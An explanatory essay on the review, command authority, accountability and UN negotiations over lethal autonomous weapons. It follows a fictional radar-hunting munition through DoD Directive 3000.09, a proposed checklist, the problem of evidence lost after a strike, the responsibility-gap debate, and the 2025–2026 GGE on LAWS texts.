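Changing a weapon after its legal review can make the review out of date. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), would have states review any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted "significant" removed as too permissive. For example, compressing the model can raise a civilian lorry's score above the munition's threshold, even though compression may look like a minor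 technical change.

The policy review comes from the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, number 3000.09. Senior officials review an autonomous weapon once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, which covers the design and the test plans, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second, which covers the test results, training and safeguards. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

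- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, and that fire at objects rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by firing at objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers

None of these exemptions covers the fictional munition, because it searches for targets instead of defending anything. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but nobody can waive the legal review. The update ordered in June 2026 may change these exemptions, so a file from late 2026 should record which version the reviewers applied.

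The directive is much less useful to the commander. Deveraux counts nearly two dozen uses of the word "appropriate" in it. Deveraux also finds that its main instruction on use, to employ the weapon with appropriate care and within the law and the ROE, could apply to any weapon.

### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux proposes to fill that gap with four "pillars": certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

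Certification means that the people who plan and launch these weapons have trained on them and passed an assessment. Deveraux would model it on the US Army's course for joint fires observers, which combines classroom work with graded simulated missions. One organisation, such as the army's artillery or aviation school, would be responsible for the training and doctrine.

Under the authority pillar, written policy would state who may release which weapon. A joint task force or division might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release less controversial ones. Deveraux warns against reserving the decision for the secretary or a theatre commander, because a tactical weapon would then hardly ever be used. Deveraux would leave the judgement to the certified staff who plan the attack. But staff can follow every step and still rely on a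 three-hour-old picture or a poor test report, so someone also has to check the quality of the information behind the plan.

The restrictions would include a planning checklist. It would cover the flight path, area and time without contact, and list permitted targets for each phase of the operation, as artillery staffs already do in an attack-guidance matrix. The unit would also record in its orders why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon. Deveraux's examples are degraded communications, a lack of air support and a unit in extreme danger. Degraded communications are an awkward reason because they make the weapon useful but also prevent anyone from calling it off.

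Accountability covers reporting and investigation after something goes wrong. Deveraux accepts that a unit being overrun will need less certainty about its targets than one planning a strike near civilians. That seems right, but the proposed checklist has no entry for how much uncertainty the commander accepted. Without one, an investigator can't tell whether the commander took a risk deliberately or overlooked it.

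### The checklist for the fictional munition

The next table shows the completed checklist for the original plan, with entries added for people nearby and the lost link. It uses the invented test figures from earlier. The commander has decided that the munition may continue without a link but must hold fire if it can't identify who is nearby.

| Entry | What the commander approves | What a proof can support | What tests can support | What rests on the commander's word |
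|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | A square 10 km on a side | No attack when the calculated position is outside | The position error under jamming and false signals | That this is the right square |
| Time without contact | Up to 55 minutes | No attack after the timer expires | That the timer keeps time and survives a restart | That the judgements made at launch will last that long |
| Target | One class of radar vehicle, score at least 0.80 | No attack below that score | 95% detection, 1% false alarms | That such vehicles are in the square, and how much civilian traffic is |
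| People nearby | Nobody within 200 metres | No attack while "clear" is false or unknown | The detector finds 80% of people in the open, 20% under trees | How often people are likely to arrive |
| Lost link | Continue attacking | The software switches modes as specified | Trials with the link cut in each phase | That nobody is likely to need to stop the attack |
| Operator | Certified for this munition | Nothing | Graded simulated missions | That this operator is fit for this mission |
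| Reason for use | Jamming, and no aircraft available | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |

Every entry in the last column comes from intelligence reports or the commander's own judgement, so the commander should note its source and when someone last checked it.

Some entries on the form also look much worse when combined. For example, the false-alarm rate and the expected traffic together mean that about half of the munition's detections would be wrong. The form should include that figure so that the commander knowingly accepts that error rate by signing.

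### The munition destroys its own evidence

When the munition attacks, the explosion destroys the camera, the computer and any log on board. Deveraux expects many strikes by such weapons to go unobserved. In one imagined mission, munitions watch an enemy supply route, and people might not even know that a strike had happened. By contrast, after the Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the battery and its crew were still there to examine.

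The directive requires autonomous weapons to be explainable to the people responsible for them. Deveraux doubts that this will always be feasible with machine learning and suggests relying more on audits and reports after the event. But an audit needs records, and most of these have to leave the munition before it explodes.

These records are easiest to collect before launch. The unit can store the exact model, rules, thresholds and maps, the completed checklist, and the intelligence pictures with the time of each. It should send a copy to someone outside the unit, because people under investigation shouldn't have the only copy of the evidence.

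Until minute 5, the munition can also send its position, pictures, scores and the state of each permission condition. If an operator has marked a vehicle, this is the time to save its picture. Headquarters can continue its own log after the link fails, including any failed attempt to send an abort order. Such an entry would show when the commander learned of a danger and how they responded.

The munition may regain contact for only a moment, so engineers should decide in advance what it sends first. Suppose it records 100 bytes a second about its own state. After 55 minutes the log is 330 kilobytes, which would take almost four and a half minutes to send over a weak link carrying 10,000 bits a second. A two-kilobyte summary would take less than two seconds and could contain the last position, the target's score and the conditions the munition treated as met.

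After an attack, a drone or satellite can photograph the site, and investigators may find fragments or witnesses if they can reach it. A munition that comes down without attacking may still have its full log, though probably in enemy territory. These logs are also a biased sample. If 60 of 100 munitions attack and 40 come down unused, any recovered logs come from those 40, so none of them shows a false alarm that led to a strike.

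### What an investigation needs

Suppose the munition hits a bus at minute 40. Investigators would have to choose between several explanations.

| Possible cause | What would show it | Does the record survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector mistook the bus for a radar vehicle | The last pictures and scores | Only if the munition managed to send them |
| The munition calculated the wrong position | Its calculated positions and the place of impact | The place of impact, but probably not the positions after minute 5 |
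| Someone loaded the wrong model or rules | A signed list of the files on board | Yes, if someone stored a copy before launch |
| The commander relied on old intelligence | The pictures, with their times | Yes |
| Headquarters knew of the danger but couldn't reach the munition | The log of failed messages | Yes |

The surviving records are mostly about people and the missing ones mostly about the machine, so investigators will find a commander's mistake more easily than a detector's. They may blame the commander because only the commander's file is complete. They can partly correct this by running the stored model on pictures of similar buses from likely angles. If it often scores them above 0.80, a false alarm is a plausible explanation, but the test can't prove it because nobody has the picture that the munition acted on.

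Deveraux wants investigations to cover the whole mission, from finding the target to choosing the munition and approving the launch. The team would include technical experts, and its findings would go to everyone who develops the weapon, trains people on it or uses it. Deveraux also suggests a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety. The database would help most with faults that every copy of a munition shares, since a unit might dismiss one mistaken strike on a bus as bad luck if it didn't know of four others.

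These proposals depend on somebody noticing the strike. A unit should therefore account for every munition it launches and send reconnaissance to look for the impact, even when nobody has complained. The GGE on LAWS draft would require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations of the law of war, so the armed force would still be investigating itself.

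### Who answers for a wrong attack

The commander is the most obvious person to hold responsible, but a wrong attack is not automatically a crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and courts differ on whether recklessness is enough. The doctrine of command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish, fits badly because a munition is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to look at the commander's own decision to launch, with the signed checklist as evidence of what the commander knew. A commander who approved the mission knowing that about half of the detections would be wrong is in a much weaker position than one who received a false test report.

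Developers are responsible for what they build and for what they tell the buyer, but suing them is difficult in the United States. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a military helicopter, a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A manufacturer that hid the fact that its weapon performed badly in snow would lose that protection.

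The state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do in the conflict, under a rule dating from the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare. If the attack broke the law of war, the state may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. But if everyone took all feasible precautions and the bus was one of the 1% of false alarms, there may have been no violation. Nobody would then owe the passengers' families anything under the law of war, although some states make voluntary payments.

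Cases like this are behind the "responsibility gap" argument. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. Sparrow thought nobody could be held responsible for deaths caused by a sufficiently autonomous weapon, because the programmers may have warned that it could choose wrongly, the commander can't control its choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

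The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in 2016 that the focus should be on whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, not on responsibility. They argued that some autonomous weapons could do so. On their view, an accident that is nobody's fault can be acceptable if the victims could fairly be asked to bear the risk. They also concluded that the public has a duty to regulate how companies design and make these weapons.

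Deveraux denies that there is a gap in responsibility, because people decide to start every mission, but adds that a commander need not lose their job over a wrong attack. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Both connect responsibility with control but disagree about whether control before launch is enough.

Sparrow's argument is weaker against the fictional munition than against a machine that keeps learning. The munition's model is fixed, and people chose its target class, threshold and search area. A more likely problem is that responsibility is spread across so many people that none of them feels responsible. The commander trusted the testers, the testers followed the requirement, and an official relaxed the requirement to keep the programme on schedule. Recording who chose each number, and on what evidence,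 would make it easier to identify a careless person without making a blameless one guilty.

### What the UN expert group agreed

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 sets out measures to keep these weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control":

- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
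- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects
- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the weapon itself without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself

The draft does not mention lost links. Its limits on time and area would still work without a link, because the munition can apply them alone. But the "and/or" in the last measure lets a state rely solely on a radio command to deactivate the munition, which would be useless once the link is lost at minute 5. A timer that disarms the munition would still work. A strict reader could object that people cannot deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner" if no signal can reach it, but the text leaves that open to interpretation.

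Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) shows that most of these measures were still in the text on 1 September, three days before the group adopted its report. Delegations then changed the text, and in a United Nations transcript from the following week, Austria complained that a few of them had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the agreed text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it. A reviewer should therefore quote the adopted report, not the earlier drafts.

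Late in the talks, states argued partly about whether human control could come before launch. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked states in 2025 whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. Turkey answered on the day of adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within parameters a human had authorised beforehand, and not to require constant direct control in every phase. That reading would suit the fictional munition, but it is one state's interpretation.

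The United States didn't want the word "control" used at all. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, American delegates argued that existing law doesn't require control and that it could restrict legitimate weapons. In March 2026 they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The group ended up with "control and human judgement". Another United Nations transcript shows that Greece accepted this word order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, while Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

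### Why the review conference left the legal form open

Supporters of a treaty came to the convention's review conference in November 2026 with considerable backing. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) counted more than 70 states that would negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from 42 a year earlier. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

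The conference agreed to less than either. Jurist reported that the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States and Russia both opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, it had also said that the weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Supporters of a treaty replied that nobody wrote the existing law with automated targeting in mind. Austria feared that states would otherwise interpret the law differently, and had warned that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing.

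Switzerland, which presided over the talks, called the compromise a significant step forward. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief said the outcome could be viewed positively or negatively, while the campaigner Beatrice Fihn dismissed it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

The Red Cross committee regretted the result and still wants binding rules. Its working paper for the group's last session proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). The fictional munition's target class would probably be allowed, since an air-defence radar is military by nature, although the radar's crew could die in the attack. Neither proposal covers what the munition does after minute 5. The group could close the loophole on deactivation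 in its next draft by requiring a mechanism that works without an outside signal.
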